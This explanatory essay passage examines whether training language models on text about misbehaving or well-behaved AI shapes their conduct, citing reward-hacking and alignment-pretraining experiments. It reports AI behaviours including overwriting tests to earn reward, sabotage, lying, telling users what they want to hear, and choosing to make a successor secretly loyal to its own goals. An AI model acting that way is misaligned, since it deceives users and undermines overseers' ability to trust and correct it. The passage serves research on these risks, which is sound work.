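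Hudson proves that, with this scoring and this way of using the forecasts, the decision-maker takes the best option in every equilibrium. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only competitive ones of this kind can guarantee such honesty. The proofs assume that every system has access to the true probabilities. In experiments in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, systems trained to compete became more accurate about all the actions, while systems trained without competition became better at predicting the chosen action and worse at predicting the rest.

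The options also have to be specific enough. A diner who asks only which restaurant he would enjoy may still order a cheap dish because the system predicted that he wouldn't like the food. But if a hospital's options are detailed, it gets a forecast of whether the patient will die under each treatment, and then decides which to give.

### Language models and descriptions of AI

A language model can't keep forecasting and acting separate in this way. It learns to predict how a text continues. When somebody asks it a question, its input is a text in which an AI assistant is about to reply, and it replies by continuing that text. What it has learned to predict about AI assistants can therefore affect how it behaves as one. Its training text includes a lot about AI, from science fiction about murderous computers to research on how AI systems might deceive people. "Self-fulfilling misalignment"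 is the idea that training a model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes it behave worse.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported preliminary experiments at Anthropic in January 2025. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by violating the intent of a request, for example by overwriting the test that grades one's code. They had a language model write two large sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude. In one set Claude always reward hacks when it can, and in the other it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but didn't demonstrate it. Both sets used the relevant words about equally often, so exposure to the vocabulary couldn't explain a difference in their effects.

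Hu and colleagues then continued training several models, most of them identified only by relative size from S to XL, on one set or the other. The XL model reward hacked in 4.7% of its responses before this training, in 9.1% after training on documents in which Claude always does so, and in 3.5% after training on documents in which Claude never does. The rate for a separate model, Haiku, rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. Documents in which Claude cheats did not raise the L model's rate.

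The worst behaviour, trying to overwrite the test, was rare. After simple training in how to format answers, the Haiku model trained on text about a cheating Claude did this in 0.09% of coding tasks, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set. More realistic training afterwards reduced the rate to roughly zero, though some subtler effects survived. Hu and colleagues also note that they used a lot of text and put it all at the end of the models' initial training, where it would stand out more than ordinary articles about AI.

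Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead trained models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. Two others were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced serious choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

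The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to its developers' goals or secretly to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but the researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503. The models chose the misaligned answer at these rates:

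| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

These figures support self-fulfilling alignment better than self-fulfilling misalignment. The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect even on questions they weren't written for, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. The documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of misaligned answers by only 6 points, and only on the matching questions. After all four models were further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose misaligned answers less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour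 may make it easier to train away later. The benefit of the good examples lasted through the further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

Removing text about AI also helped, which suggests that ordinary web text does some harm. But training on less text about AI may also make a model worse at interpreting the questions. Tice and colleagues could afford only one full training run for each kind of text, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance. Their models were far smaller than the leading ones, and choosing between two written answers is much easier than carrying out a deception. Training on the documents about good behaviour also lowered the models' average score on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

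### Whether a model endorses the description it acts out

The model that read about well-behaved AI might have come to see good behaviour as worthwhile, or it might only have learned that AI assistants behave well. With the robots, we could distinguish these possibilities by swapping either the stranger's announcement or the prizes. Both experiments on language models swapped the equivalent of the announcement, and the models' behaviour changed, as the prophecy robot's would have.

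But the documents also contained reasons for the predicted behavior. Those about a cheating Claude were based partly on the prediction that Claude will always reward hack, and partly on the claim that reward hacking is the most efficient way to get reward, which gives anyone who wants reward a reason to do it. Tice and colleagues' documents explained why the AI rejected the other option. A model could have responded to these reasons, and we can't tell from the overall rates which part of the documents had the effect.

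Hu and colleagues asked the models to think on a scratchpad before answering, and this written reasoning provides some evidence. In the XL model, reasoning about how to get reward rose from 0.5% of responses to 7.3% after the model read about a cheating Claude. It also rose to 2.2% after the model read about an honest Claude, perhaps because some of those documents presented following the user's intent as the best way to get reward. When the smallest model read about an honest Claude, it often just recalled facts from the documents without reasoning about the task, like the friend who only predicted that he would gamble away his money.

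We shouldn't rely too heavily on the scratchpads, though. In some of the tests, reading the documents changed how often models told users what they wanted to hear, even when the models had to answer immediately. The written reasoning can't have been necessary for the change in those cases.

A model may also learn what sort of system it is from its own behaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a later Anthropic experiment on models that learned to cheat during training. Strict instructions against cheating made the models more likely to sabotage and lie, so Anthropic tried telling them during training that cheating was allowed. One possible explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns that it is disobedient, while one that has permission doesn't. If so, the model is a little like the record robot,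 except that what it learns from its record depends on how somebody described its actions.

A better test of endorsement would separate predictions from reasons. Researchers could train one model on documents that only describe AI systems accepting shutdown, and another on documents that only explain why accepting it is usually a good idea, then ask both about a case where the usual reasons don't apply, such as a system that is keeping a patient alive and receives a shutdown order from a thief. If a model accepts shutdown there as readily as in ordinary cases, it is probably following the description. If it refuses there but accepts in ordinary cases, its behaviour depends on the reasons.

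Researchers could also tell a model that they had invented the documents and see whether its behaviour changes. A model that had only trusted them would lose its grounds for expecting AI systems to behave as the documents describe, while one that had accepted the reasons in them could still act on those reasons. Researchers would learn less by asking the model whether it approves of its training, because it could have learned to say yes from the same documents.
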